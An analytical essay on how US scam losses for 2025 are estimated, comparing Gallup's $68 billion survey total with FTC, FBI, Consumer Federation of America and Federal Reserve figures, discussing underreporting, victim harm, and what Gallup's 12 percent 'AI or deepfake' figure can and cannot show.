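The best-known case against estimates of this kind is *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley. It argued that surveys of cybercrime losses were so unreliable that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings".

Florêncio and Herley argue that mistakes about losses don't cancel out as they might in a poll about voting. A person who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, but can overstate it by any amount. *Good News on Security* (2012), a SiliconANGLE article about their work, points out that nobody can report a loss of minus $2 million to balance somebody else's imaginary $2 million. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the bias is always upward.

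The "sex" in their title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. The two averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the gap comes from a few men who report very many partners, and it almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20. If one man reports 100 partners when he has had 50, it takes 16 men with the median number of partners, each reporting half his own true number, to cancel the exaggeration.

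Their examples from financial surveys are closer to Gallup's problem. In the Federal Reserve's 1983 survey of household finances, one incorrectly recorded answer raised the estimate of total US household wealth by $1 trillion, or 10%. In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two people's answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the total, roughly tripling it. That survey had about 5,000 respondents, nearly as many as Gallup's.

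The bias doesn't always run upward, though. Because a reported loss can't be below zero, no one can understate a loss by more than its full amount, but many people can still understate theirs, and a few can hide very large ones. Florêncio and Herley themselves cite a study in which dieters under-reported what they had eaten by 47% on average, even though food intake can't be below zero either. The direction depends on what people are inclined to exaggerate or hide, and scam victims have reasons to do both because they are often angry and often ashamed. In Gallup's survey, a single wrong answer can still add many billions of dollars to the estimate, and there is no reason to expect another wrong answer to cancel it out.

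Florêncio and Herley also argued that a representative sample of people is not a representative sample of money. In the wealth data they used, the richest 1% owned about a third of everything, so a survey of 1,000 households would have to estimate that third from about ten of them. The Federal Reserve therefore added a separate sample of 438 very wealthy households to its main sample of 3,824. Gallup could not similarly add people with large scam losses because no list of them exists. Complaint files might supply some, but would miss anyone who had not complained.

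They suggested dividing the mean by the median as a simple test of how concentrated losses are. They gave a ratio of about 4.12 for US wealth and wrote that anything higher would require an impractically large sample. The 4.12 appears to be a mistake, because in their mathematical model of wealth it is the ratio of the mean to the smallest value, and the mean is only about 2.4 times the median. Gallup's household scams have a ratio of 11, so they fail the test whether the limit is 4.12 or 2.4.

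The FBI complaint figures that Florêncio and Herley called "eye-popping", a mean loss of $5,580 and a median of $575, happen to be almost the same as Gallup's. They calculated that with losses this uneven, the top 1% of victims would account for 78% of the money. In Gallup's survey, that would be about five of the 472 people, and their losses would have to average roughly $400,000. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's description of the costlier scams as reaching into the tens of thousands of dollars, so Florêncio and Herley's calculation probably overstates how concentrated these losses are. Their broader warning still applies, because it depends only on the published gap between the mean and the median.

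They also object that victims are so rare that even a large survey contains few real ones, and that false reports can inflate the total loss just as they inflate the number of victims. They calculated that one survey of 4,000 people had based its estimate of phishing losses on about three victims. Gallup had about 280, which is far more but still few for losses this uneven. The total also depends on who responds. If victims were 20% more likely than other people to answer the survey, the estimated number of victims would be almost 20% too high, and so would the total loss if the victims who answered had typical losses.

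Gallup avoided several faults that Florêncio and Herley criticised. It drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel, and it published its method, both the mean and the median loss, and intervals that allow for the lopsided losses. It asked how much the victim had lost, whereas some older surveys asked how much people thought the thief had gained. It also based the total only on respondents who had been scammed themselves, which excluded guesses about other people's losses.

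Gallup doesn't mention any checks on the largest answers, which affect the total most. The 2006 identity theft total would have been about three times as high without such checks. Gallup interviewed 20 victims or members of their households at length but did not independently verify victims' accounts, and it doesn't say whether any of the 20 had reported one of the largest losses. It could have phoned the ten people with the largest losses to confirm the amounts, or published the total with and without them. Either step would have helped readers judge the reliability of the $68 billion estimate more than a larger sample of small losses could.

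If the answers are broadly honest, the total was almost certainly in the tens of billions of dollars or somewhat above, not $1 billion or $1 trillion, so Florêncio and Herley's "no faith whatever" is still too harsh for this survey. The survey is much less useful for measuring change. The FTC's estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley thought such swings were more likely to be noise than real changes. If Gallup repeated its survey with a sample of the same size, the new total would have to differ from $68 billion by about $60 billion for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

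## Why other totals for scam losses differ

The largest of four national totals for scam losses in 2025 is more than nine times the smallest. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to a congressional committee, gives $15.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $20.9 billion, and Gallup's survey gives $68 billion. The highest total, $148 billion, comes from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Its report *The Scam Economy* (2026) put losses for 2024 at $119 billion, and the group raised its estimate when the FBI published new data.

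| Source | Total for 2025 | Whose losses | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | $15.9 billion | Consumers, from fraud of any kind | Adding up reports |
| FBI | $20.9 billion | People and businesses, from internet crime | Adding up complaints |
| Gallup | $68 billion | Adults whom a scammer personally deceived | Survey |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion | The same as the FBI's | Multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1 |

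The two complaint totals have no sampling error, and a false report adds only the amount stated in it, but the totals leave out victims who never filed a complaint.

### What the two complaint totals include

The FTC's total comes from about 3 million fraud reports. People file some of them directly with the FTC, and nearly 180 other sources send the rest, including IC3, state attorneys general, Microsoft and Western Union. Because IC3 passes some of its complaints to the FTC, adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

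Many of the people who file fraud reports have lost nothing. In 2024, about 74% of the reports from people aged 60 and over described no loss, according to the FTC. Investment scams account for about half the money reported in 2025, or $7.9 billion. (Gallup's notes describe the $16 billion as a total for the fiscal year, which ends in September, but the FTC's testimony lists it alongside totals for calendar years.)

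IC3's total is higher largely because it includes crimes other than scams, as well as losses by businesses. About $3.2 billion of the $20.9 billion, including losses from data breaches and ransomware, falls outside the category that the FBI calls "cyber-enabled fraud".

The fraud category includes $3.0 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal hacks or imitates an email account to redirect a payment. The average loss across these 24,768 complaints was about $123,000. Most of the money presumably belonged to companies, although the payroll scam that one woman described to Gallup worked the same way. Without business email compromise and the crimes that aren't fraud, IC3's total would be about $14.7 billion, slightly less than the FTC's.

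### How often victims report a scam

Victims reported 79% of the household scams in Gallup's survey to at least one organisation. They reported 55% to a bank or other financial institution, 25% to a payment app, and 18% to state or local law enforcement. They reported 10% to the FTC and 7% to federal law enforcement. Some victims contacted both, so 13% of scams were reported to at least one of the two.

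In about two-thirds of cases, the victim told someone about the scam, but not the FTC or federal law enforcement. Banks and payment companies must know about many scams that never appear in the federal totals.

The federal reporting rate rose with the size of the loss:

| Amount lost | Share reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

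Gallup also asked why victims had not reported a scam. Respondents said the victim didn't think a report would help get the money back in 75% of these cases, didn't think it would help stop future scams in 64%, and didn't know where to report it in 58%. These answers cover only the fifth of scams that victims reported to nobody, or about 100 cases, so each percentage could be off by about ten points by chance. They also don't explain why someone who phoned the bank didn't also contact the FTC.

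Not knowing where to report a scam probably explains part of that. Only 35% of all adults said they would know where to report a $5,000 scam. A man in his twenties who lost money to a fake seller told Gallup, "I wouldn't know who to go to." The woman who fell for the "secret shopper" job did go to the police, who told her they couldn't do much. She had also feared criminal charges for her part in the scheme.

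Victims who expect little from reporting a scam have some basis for that view. Among those who reported, 53% were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied. By recipient, 34% of those who reported to a bank were satisfied, compared with 19% of those who reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, though the second figure is based on only 59 cases.

### Whether underreporting explains the gap

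Gallup says its total differs from the FTC's because some scams go unreported and because the two totals cover different types of scams. Gallup's own reporting rates can be used to test the first explanation.

The FTC's $16 billion is about 24% of $68 billion, while victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. This gap would be expected if people report large losses more often. Dividing $16 billion by 13%, which gives a national total of more than $120 billion, assumes that reported and unreported scams have the same average loss.

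Reporting rates by loss size allow a closer prediction. Scams that cost $2,000 or more accounted for roughly 90% or more of the money lost in Gallup's survey, and victims reported 20% of these scams. If victims reported 11% of the smaller scams, federal agencies should have heard about roughly 19% of the money lost. The actual figure of 24% would fit if the reporting rate keeps rising for losses above $2,000, which seems likely.

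This checks whether the numbers are consistent but does not prove that the $68 billion is correct. Chance alone could put Gallup's total anywhere from $33 billion to $114 billion. The FTC's $16 billion is 48% of the lower figure and 14% of the upper one, so the share of dollars exceeds 13% across the range. The numbers would still be consistent if Gallup's estimate were $40 billion too high.

The two percentages also measure different things, because the FTC's database includes reports from state agencies and some Better Business Bureaus, which Gallup's 13% excludes. The share of scams that reach the database should therefore be above 13%, even if people were equally likely to report large and small losses. The FTC also accepts reports of frauds that may not meet Gallup's definition of a scam, and people may exaggerate some of the losses they report.

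The survey matches federal data less well on the number of complaints than on dollar losses. If 15.5 million adults were victims and 7% of them reported to federal law enforcement, there should have been about 1.1 million reports. IC3, the main place to file one, received only 452,868 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, some of them from businesses. Its total for all types of crime, 1,008,597, was also slightly below 1.1 million. Sampling error in the 7% could reduce the expected number to about 700,000, which is still well above the number of fraud complaints.

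Some victims may have contacted other federal agencies, or filed their complaints with IC3 under another type of crime. Respondents may also have overstated how often they or their relatives reported scams, perhaps because they didn't know which agency took the report. Or Gallup's estimate of the number of victims may be too high, in which case the $68 billion estimate would be too high as well. The complaint counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

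### The FTC's own adjustment

The FTC has tried to estimate unreported losses from its own data. For 2024, when people reported about $12.8 billion, the FTC estimated that the true total was between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. The range is this wide almost entirely because the FTC doesn't know what share of very large losses people report.

The evidence on reporting comes mainly from a 2020 study by the economist Devesh Raval. He took customer records from nine companies that the FTC had pursued for fraud and checked how many of the customers had complained, so the study doesn't rely on people remembering whether they did. On average, 2.0% of customers had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study provides no direct evidence about how often people report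 losses that large. In 2024, 13% of the people who reported a loss to the FTC had lost at least $10,000, but they accounted for 93% of the money reported lost.

The FTC divided the reported losses in each size group by an assumed reporting rate. Its high estimate uses a rate of 6.7% for every loss of $1,000 or more. Its low estimate assumes that everybody who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
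|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (100%) |
| All losses | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

(Because of rounding, the columns don't add up exactly.)

The 100% reporting rate assumed for large losses is too high, because some people who lose their savings surely tell no one, and the 6.7% rate is probably too low, because reporting rises with the size of the loss. If the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more were 10%, the same calculation would give a total of about $138 billion. At 20%, the rate Gallup found for losses of $2,000 or more, the total would be about $79 billion, not far from Gallup's estimate for the following year. At 50%, it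 would be about $43 billion.

The figures for smaller losses agree less closely. Gallup's respondents reported 11% of losses between $125 and $1,999 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, several times the 2.0% that Raval found in the cases with small average losses, even though his figure includes complaints to other organisations that send their data to the FTC. The nine companies may not have been typical, and some of their customers may not have realised that the companies had cheated them. But the difference would also arise if survey respondents said they had reported scams when they hadn't.

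People often cite only the top of the FTC's range. In its March 2026 testimony, the FTC told Congress that the cost of fraud in 2024 could have been "as high as $195.9 billion" and did not mention its lower estimate of $31.3 billion. Before the Gallup survey, the Stop Scams Alliance used $158 billion, the top of the FTC's range for 2023, which began at $24 billion. Gallup's $68 billion is within both ranges, so it does not contradict the FTC's estimates, although it is far below the figures people usually quote.

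### Where the $148 billion comes from

The Consumer Federation of America bases its estimate on a finding from the 2017 federal fraud survey that about 14% of victims reported the fraud to law enforcement. The federation's July update multiplies IC3's $20.877 billion by 7.1 (1 ÷ 0.14, rounded) to get $148.2 billion.

This treats the share of victims who report as if it were the share of lost money that is reported. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that the two can differ and that "large-dollar scams may be more likely to be reported", but it uses 14% for dollars and defends the choice in an appendix. This assumes that victims who didn't report lost as much on average as those who did.

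The effect is clearest in the Federation's $125.6 billion estimate for cyber-enabled fraud alone. IC3 received 452,868 complaints in this category, with an average loss of about $39,000. Multiplying by 7.1 therefore implies about 3.2 million cases with the same average loss, whereas Gallup's estimate implies about 15.5 million victims who lost an average of $4,371. Since victims seldom report the smallest losses, unreported scams are unlikely to cost as much on average as reported ones.

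The multiplier is also probably too low for the number of cases. The 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, but many people who tell the local police never file a complaint with IC3, so IC3's data probably include less than 14% of cases. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 7% of scams to any federal law enforcement agency, and using that figure would double the multiplier. Underestimating the number of cases may partly offset overestimating their average cost, but nobody knows by how much.

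The federal survey asked individual adults about fraud, so its reporting rate is weak evidence of how often companies report. The Federation nevertheless uses that rate to estimate $21.6 billion in losses from business email compromise. Removing those losses and counting only cyber-enabled fraud lowers the Federation's estimate from $148 billion to about $104 billion, which is inside Gallup's interval. Much of the apparent conflict between the two estimates therefore comes from differences in what they cover, apart from any disagreement about how often people report.

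The Federation calls its choice of 14% conservative, but its own report also cites higher reporting rates, which would produce lower totals. A 2024 survey by IPX1031, a company that handles property exchanges, found that 43% of people reported scam attempts to what it called relevant authorities. A Pew Research Center poll found that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack had contacted law enforcement. Dividing IC3's total by each of the rates in the Federation's report gives very different answers:

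| Source of the rate | Share reported | Reported to | Implied losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031 | 43% | "Relevant authorities" | $49 billion |
| Pew Research Center | 26% | Law enforcement | $80 billion |
| 2017 federal survey | 14% | Law enforcement | $149 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | About 10% | Law enforcement | $209 billion |
| FTC surveys | 2.6% | Government agencies | $803 billion |

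The IPX1031 rate probably includes calls to banks and is a poor match for IC3 complaints. Even so, the table shows why the Federation's "at least" is too strong for its 2024 estimate. The Federation also lists a rate of about 7%, which it calculated by comparing the losses reported to the FTC for 2022 with the FTC's high estimate of the true losses. This rate isn't independent evidence of underreporting, because the FTC's high estimates depend on assumed reporting rates.

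The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), contains a smaller inconsistency. It puts the loss at $1,009 per household, but $148.2 billion divided among the country's 132.7 million households is about $1,117. The Federation's state tables show that the $1,009 comes from a lower total of $134 billion, which covers only complaints from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The remaining complaints presumably came from US territories, people abroad or people who gave no location, so some of the $148 billion may not have been lost by Americans.

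Like the Stop Scams Alliance, the Federation has an interest in how large the problem appears. The Federation is suing Meta, one of the funders of Gallup's survey, over scam advertisements on its platforms. But it published its multiplier and other estimates of the reporting rate, so readers can replace its 14% rate with one they find more convincing.

### The Federal Reserve's estimate

The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), also based on a survey, provides the closest independent comparison with Gallup's total. It estimates that adults lost $100 billion to fraud not involving credit cards and recovered $44 billion, for a net loss of $56 billion. Gallup's $68 billion is a loss before recoveries, so the comparable figure is $100 billion.

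Typical losses were similar in the Federal Reserve's and Gallup's surveys. The median was $500 in both, and a quarter of victims lost at least about $1,800 in the Federal Reserve's survey and $2,000 in Gallup's. The totals differ because of the largest losses. If about 5.2% of adults lost money, the Federal Reserve's total implies a mean loss of roughly $7,000, compared with Gallup's $4,371.

Some of that difference may be due to thefts from debit cards and bank accounts, which the Federal Reserve counted and Gallup did not. The choice of incident probably narrowed the difference, because the Federal Reserve asked about the most recent fraud and Gallup asked about the most costly. The rest could be due to chance, since the $100 billion is inside Gallup's interval and the Federal Reserve's total must also have a wide margin of error.

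One of the Federal Reserve's respondents reported losing $5 million. If that person had been given the weight of a typical victim in Gallup's survey, this answer alone would have added about $275 billion to the national total. The Federal Reserve excluded the answer from its tables of typical losses but doesn't say whether the $100 billion includes it.

The previous year's figure is of limited use for judging how stable these estimates are. *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2024* (Larrimore, Lloro and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fraud not involving credit cards cost adults $63 billion. If that is net of recoveries, as the wording suggests, the comparable figure for 2025 was about a tenth lower. If it is the loss before recoveries, the total rose by more than half in 2025, while the share of adults affected stayed at 8%.

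The Federal Reserve's respondents also seem to have reported fraud more often than Gallup's. Just over two-thirds contacted their bank or financial company, and nearly 4 in 10 told law enforcement, a credit bureau or a government agency. The second figure covers a much broader group of organizations than Gallup's 13%, since it includes local police and credit bureaus, which are private companies. People may also be more likely to report an unexplained withdrawal than a payment they made themselves, because they have less reason to feel embarrassed and a better chance of a refund.

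### Why there is no official total

In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 16 recommendations, which included producing a single national estimate, a national strategy against scams and a common definition. GAO later told Congress that at least 13 agencies were working against scams, largely independently of one another. The FBI agreed to lead work on a strategy, according to Financial Planning's *Rising scam risk calls for coordinated prevention strategy, study says*. The FBI disagreed with the recommendations to produce an estimate, adopt a common definition and measure whether its consumer education worked.

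By March 2026 the agencies had not produced a common definition or a single estimate. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the FBI and the FTC cited differences in their legal authority and mandates. The strategy had progressed further, and GAO said the FBI had recently outlined some actions for it. The FBI's annual report also mentions a recent executive order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres.

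The FBI and the FTC are right that their different mandates call for different categories. The FBI's IC3 also handles attacks on companies, and the FTC also deals with deceptive businesses that aren't outright criminals. But both agencies could still mark which complaints meet a shared definition of a scam and remove duplicates before adding up the losses.

A combined complaint total would still leave out the 87% of scams that, according to Gallup, never reach the FTC or federal law enforcement. To estimate the losses from those scams, the government would need a survey large enough to include many victims with six-figure losses, or a study like Raval's that covers scams of that size. Banks could help with such a study because they often know which customers sent large payments to scammers. Investigators could then check how many of those customers had filed a complaint.

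## How the scams reached victims and what harm they did

Most scam attempts fail. Gallup found that 41% of adults, or about 110 million people, noticed at least one attempt a day in 2025. If 15.5 million adults lost money over the year, about 42,000 did so on an average day, so at least 2,500 people noticed an attempt for each one who lost money. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found a higher share facing attempts every day.

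The details of the successful scams come from the 472 respondents who described a scam in their household. About 4 in 10 of them were not the victims, so they may not have known every detail. The percentages also count each scam equally, regardless of how much money was lost.

### Where the scams started

When respondents picked one option for how the scam began, 17% chose a purchase on a website, 15% a phone call, 12% a post on social media and 10% a text message. The order of the top three could be due to chance. The remaining 46% chose other options, including a direct message on social media or a messaging app.

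Some of these options overlap. Someone who orders shoes from a fake shop after seeing its advert on Facebook could reasonably choose either the website purchase or the social media post. Direct messages were also a separate option, so 12% is probably well below the share of scams in which social media played a part at the start. The FTC groups all contact through social media together, and it accounted for 28% of the 2025 reports in which people had lost money. Websites and apps accounted for 31%, phone calls for 11%, emails for 10% and texts for 7%.

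More than 40% of the people who told the FTC they had lost money to a social media scam had ordered something from an advert. But investment scams took $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion in reported social media losses, often by leading people to fake trading platforms that showed invented profits.

The FTC also found that people reported losing more money to scams that started on Facebook than on any other social media platform. Gallup's charts do not compare individual platforms, so they cannot be used to check this finding. Meta, which owns Facebook, helped pay for the Gallup survey.

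Email features much more in scam attempts than in losses. When Consumer Reports asked people about their most recent cyberattack or scam attempt, 29% said it began with an email and 10% said it began on social media. Most people probably recognise a suspicious email as an attempt and delete it. A fake shop's advert looks like any other advert, and people who scroll past it never learn that it was a scam. One woman told Gallup that she "went looking for the scam" when she bought fraudulent airline tickets after an online search.

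In the AP-NORC poll, adults aged 60 or over were more likely than younger adults to report scam attempts every day. Yet Gallup found that people of all ages lost money at about the same rate. Older people may be better at resisting scams, or quicker to label an unwanted call a scam.

### How scammers talked to their victims

Phone calls, text messages and emails each featured in about 45% of the scams, and half of all scams involved at least two methods of communication. Gallup reports that 70% of the scams with a phone call also included texts, so about 14% of all scams involved a call but no texts. Some victims selected no method, perhaps because they had simply bought something from a website.

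Asked to name the method the scammer used most, 21% of respondents chose phone calls, 19% text messages, 17% emails and 16% direct messages. Together, the three written methods were the main method in 52% of scams.

The 20 long interviews show how a scammer can move a victim from one channel to another. Gallup did not verify these accounts, including what people said about particular platforms, and 20 cases are too few to show how common each kind of scam is.

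A woman in her twenties applied for a freelance job she saw on a professional networking site. She checked the company first and found an active website and a page with employee profiles. The supposed employer emailed her, moved the conversation to text messages, and then interviewed her on Microsoft Teams entirely in writing, with no audio or video.

Another woman, in her thirties, was looking for a house to rent. She viewed one by appointment and filled in paperwork through what looked like an ordinary electronic signing service. She lost the first month's rent of $1,250 and two further months' rent, which was all the money she and her ex-husband had saved for the move.

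### What the scammers pretended to be

Websites that collected financial or personal information were involved in 40% of the scams. Advance fees, where the victim pays up front for something that never comes, were involved in 24%, and investment opportunities in 19%. Claims that the victim owed money and claims about computer problems were each involved in 17%. A scam could involve more than one of these. One interviewee was trying to register her car on what she thought was a government website when it asked for her bank details. She hesitated, but she had paid for her registration that way before.

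Gallup also asked whom the scammer had impersonated. The most common answers were:

- a tech support worker (19%)
- a bank or credit union employee (15%)
- somebody in government, politics or law enforcement (14%)
- a financial adviser (13%)

Victims would not usually expect to recognise these people. Scammers also pose as friends and relatives, and older people report this more often. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults aged 60 or over who had encountered scam attempts said some involved this kind of impersonation, compared with 6% of those under 30.

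### How the money moved and whether it came back

In 49% of the scams, the victim personally sent money to the scammer. Payment apps such as Zelle, PayPal and Cash App were the most common means (42%), followed by credit or debit cards (31%). In 44% of all scams, the victim gave the scammer account details or personal identification. These victims had a median loss of $500, compared with $350 for the others.

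Together, these two figures mean that in at least 7% of scams the victim neither sent money nor handed over any details. Some respondents may not have counted an ordinary online purchase as sending money to a scammer, in which case 49% is too low.

Victims recovered nothing in 66% of the scams. Gallup says this was broadly true for both payment apps and cards, but surveys by Consumer Reports and the Federal Reserve found large differences between payment methods. Consumer Reports measured how many people got money back after a digital scam or cyberattack, while the Federal Reserve measured how many fraud victims had unrecovered losses.

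| Payment method | Recovered money (Consumer Reports) | Left with an unrecovered loss (Federal Reserve) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 61% | Not included |
| Debit card | 45% | 31% |
| Bank transfer | 37% | Nearly 40% |
| Payment app | 15% | 52% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% | 65% |

(The two columns do not add up to 100% because they come from different surveys, and because some people in the Federal Reserve's group never lost any money.)

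Gallup's result may differ because it combined credit and debit cards, and because probably only about 70 of its cases involved a card payment. Its definition of a scam also matters. Bagdoyan explained in a 2025 report for the Government Accountability Office that federal law generally does not require banks to refund a payment that the account holder authorised, even if a scammer tricked them into it. Account holders never authorised the debit card thefts in the Federal Reserve's figures, so Gallup's victims had a weaker claim to a refund on average. Money sent through payment apps also arrives quickly and is difficult to get back.

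### Financial hardship

Scams caused severe financial hardship for 21% of affected households and moderate hardship for another 25%. Among affected households with incomes under $80,000, about the national median, the figures were 28% and 30%, or 58% combined. If this group made up about half of affected households, or slightly more, the combined figure for higher-income households would be around 30%.

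Many Americans have so little saved that losing a few hundred dollars can cause real hardship. Nearly half of the households reported such hardship, though the median loss was only $500. The Federal Reserve found that 40% of adults with incomes under $50,000 could not cover a $100 emergency from savings alone, and 61% could not cover $500. The median fraud loss in that income group was $400. A woman in her sixties who lost $100 to a fake job offer told Gallup that the money could have paid for a month's petrol, and that her household already relied on food pantries.

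Getting the money back did not always prevent hardship. Among respondents whose household recovered everything, 17% still reported severe hardship and 21% moderate hardship. This group must have had fewer than 160 people, so the combined 38% has a margin of error of at least about nine points. Even a temporary loss can do damage, as one woman found when she had to wait three days for her money while living pay cheque to pay cheque. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the stress when they answered a question about their finances.

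### Emotional harm

The experience harmed the mental health or wellbeing of 73% of respondents, including 28% who called the effect very negative. When someone else in the household was the victim, 65% still said their own wellbeing had suffered, so the share among personal victims must have been close to 80%.

Gallup concludes that emotional harm was more widespread than financial hardship, but the two questions had different answer scales. For finances, respondents could choose "a small financial hardship", and Gallup left those answers out of its 46% figure for hardship. For wellbeing, the mildest negative answer was "moderately negative". Victims who were only briefly upset had to choose between that and "no impact", so the 73% figure for emotional harm may include small effects. The 28% who chose "very negative" are better evidence of serious distress, although Gallup did not use a clinical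 measure or compare victims with similar people who had not been scammed.

The interviews may help explain these answers. Besides shame and self-blame, victims often described stress and a sense of betrayal, and Gallup says they did so however much they had lost. The woman who fell for the rental scam said the emotional stress was worse than the loss, because she had found the house and her ex-husband had trusted her with his share of the money.

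Other people sometimes add to the self-blame. Bera (2025), in *A Pervasive Threat*, analysed a survey of 3,812 adults for the Aspen Institute and found that 14% of those who reported a fraud or scam to an institution felt blamed. The share was 23% in households with incomes under $50,000 and 7% in those with $100,000 or more. The survey also covered unauthorised charges, for which few people would blame the customer, so the share may be higher among people deceived by a scammer.

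Ash notes that some victims also became less willing to buy online or deal with unfamiliar businesses. One woman who had tried to buy her daughter a necklace and earrings through a fraudulent advert later found them on another site but was afraid to order them. This kind of harm also costs honest sellers money, and no estimate of scam losses includes it.

### Where AI could have played a part

About 45% of the scams involved a phone call, in which a scammer could use a cloned voice. Some of the rest may have included a video call, a voice message or an advert with a faked celebrity, but others, like the freelance job scam, took place entirely in writing and so could not have used a cloned voice or a faked face.

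Even on the phone, a scammer often has no reason to copy a particular person's voice. Few people know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a confident caller can impersonate it without voice cloning. Cloning is more useful for imitating a relative or an employer, but scammers can often do that in writing too. The woman who sent $60 to a friend's hijacked account didn't need to hear the friend speak. Adam Pratter, whose story Claims Journal reprinted, sent money to someone from a dating app who claimed to be on military deployment and unable to buy food. He realised it was a scam only because the requests kept coming.

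Websites, adverts and messages are different, because scammers can make them with AI without the victim seeing any sign of it. The people behind the freelance job scam could have written the company's website, the employee profiles and the interview questions themselves or with a chatbot, and the applicant would have seen much the same thing. Fake shops and phishing emails are also much older than chatbots, so their use in a scam is not evidence of AI. But a respondent who took "AI or a deepfake" to mean a cloned voice or a faked video could have answered no for many scams in which a chatbot wrote every message.

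## What the 12 percent AI figure measures

Gallup gave the 472 people who described a household scam a list of features and asked, "Did the scam include any of the following?" One feature was AI or a deepfake, and 12% said the scam included it.

A scam could have several of these features, so the 12% can include investment scams and advance-fee scams rather than being a separate category of "AI scams." For example, a scam that used a fake celebrity video to draw a victim to a fraudulent trading site could count under AI, websites and investments.

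### The wording of the question

Gallup published the full wording of six questions, but the AI question isn't one of them. The report calls it "AI or a deepfake" without defining either term or mentioning voice cloning. Someone who heard a clone of a grandson's voice and later learned it was fake would probably say yes, though someone who thinks of deepfakes only as videos might not.

The word "include" is vague too. A respondent could say yes because the scammer's photographs looked artificial or because a chatbot seemed to be writing the messages. Some people may call any automated voice on the phone AI. A person who paid for a trading robot that supposedly used AI to pick shares could also truthfully say that the scam included AI, even if no such robot existed.

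Gallup relied on respondents to judge whether AI was used, and warns in a note that "the use of AI may be difficult to evaluate or detect". About 4 in 10 of them were describing something that had happened to someone else.

Gallup's chart covers only the "yes" answers, so the other 88% did not necessarily say that the scam involved no AI. Gallup doesn't say how many people skipped the item, or whether they could answer "don't know", as they could when it asked whether a scam had happened at all. That option matters more for AI than for most items on the list, because victims know whether they paid an advance fee, but many can only guess how a scammer produced a message or a picture.

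### About 57 people

Twelve per cent of 472 is about 57 respondents. The actual number who said yes may be slightly different, because Gallup weighted the answers.

The margin of ±5.2 points that Gallup gives for this group applies to a 50% answer. It is narrower for a 12% answer, because √(0.12 × 0.88) is about 0.325 and √(0.5 × 0.5) is 0.5:

5.2 × 0.325 ÷ 0.5 = 3.4 points

With sampling error, the 12% figure has a range of 8.6% to 15.4%. This is too wide to rank AI against categories with similar shares, such as scammers who posed as financial advisers (13%) or as someone in government, politics or law enforcement (14%).

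Readers would learn very little from breaking the 57 down further. If half of them had lost more than $500, the margin of error on that 50 percent would be about 15 points either way. Gallup left some groups out of its report because they were too small, though it doesn't say whether victims of scams with AI were among them.

The 12% figure supports one national estimate. About 10% of adults reported a household scam, and 12% of those said it included AI or a deepfake. Together, these figures imply that about 1.2% of all adults, or 3.2 million people, would say that AI featured in their household's most costly scam of 2025. Sampling error puts the range at roughly 2.3 to 4.1 million. Not all of these adults were victims themselves, and a couple who both knew about one scam would count as two people.

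### What does not follow from the 12%

Twelve per cent of $68 billion is $8.2 billion, but Gallup published no estimate of losses to scams that used AI. Even if personal victims reported AI as often as the wider household group, the total would depend heavily on how much those scams cost compared with others:

| Average loss when the scam included AI | Share of all money lost | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
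| Half as much as in other scams | 6% | $4.3 billion |
| The same | 12% | $8.2 billion |
| Twice as much | 21% | $14.6 billion |
| Five times as much | 41% | $27.6 billion |

Some evidence suggests the average is higher. In the FBI's 2025 data, complaints that referred to AI had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. But much of that difference comes from the kinds of crime involved, and people who complain to the FBI have lost far more than typical victims, so the ratio can't be applied directly to the survey.

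A national estimate of AI scam losses based on Gallup's survey responses would be nearly useless. If 12% of the roughly 280 personal victims reported that the scam involved AI, the estimate would rest on about 34 people, and one or two large losses could dominate it.

Multiplying 12% by 15 million victims, which gives 1.8 million, relies less on assumptions. It avoids the problem of averages but still assumes that scams against personal victims used AI as often as those in the household group as a whole, which may not be true. People describing someone else's scam may not know that a voice or video was fake, which would make the share among personal victims higher than 12%. But scams against other household members cost more on average, and if expensive scams use AI more often, the share among personal victims would be lower. If it was 9%, there were about 1.4 million such victims, and if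 it was 15%, about 2.3 million. Even if the share in the sample was exactly 12%, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 1.2 to 2.5 million.

The survey doesn't show how much of the 12% involved deepfakes rather than other uses of AI, because Gallup asked about both in one item. All 57 people in that group could have been thinking of chatbots, or they could all have been thinking of faked videos.

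The figure also covers only the most costly scam in each household. The share among all scams could be higher than 12% if scammers use AI mainly to run many cheap fake shops, or lower if they save it for large investment frauds.

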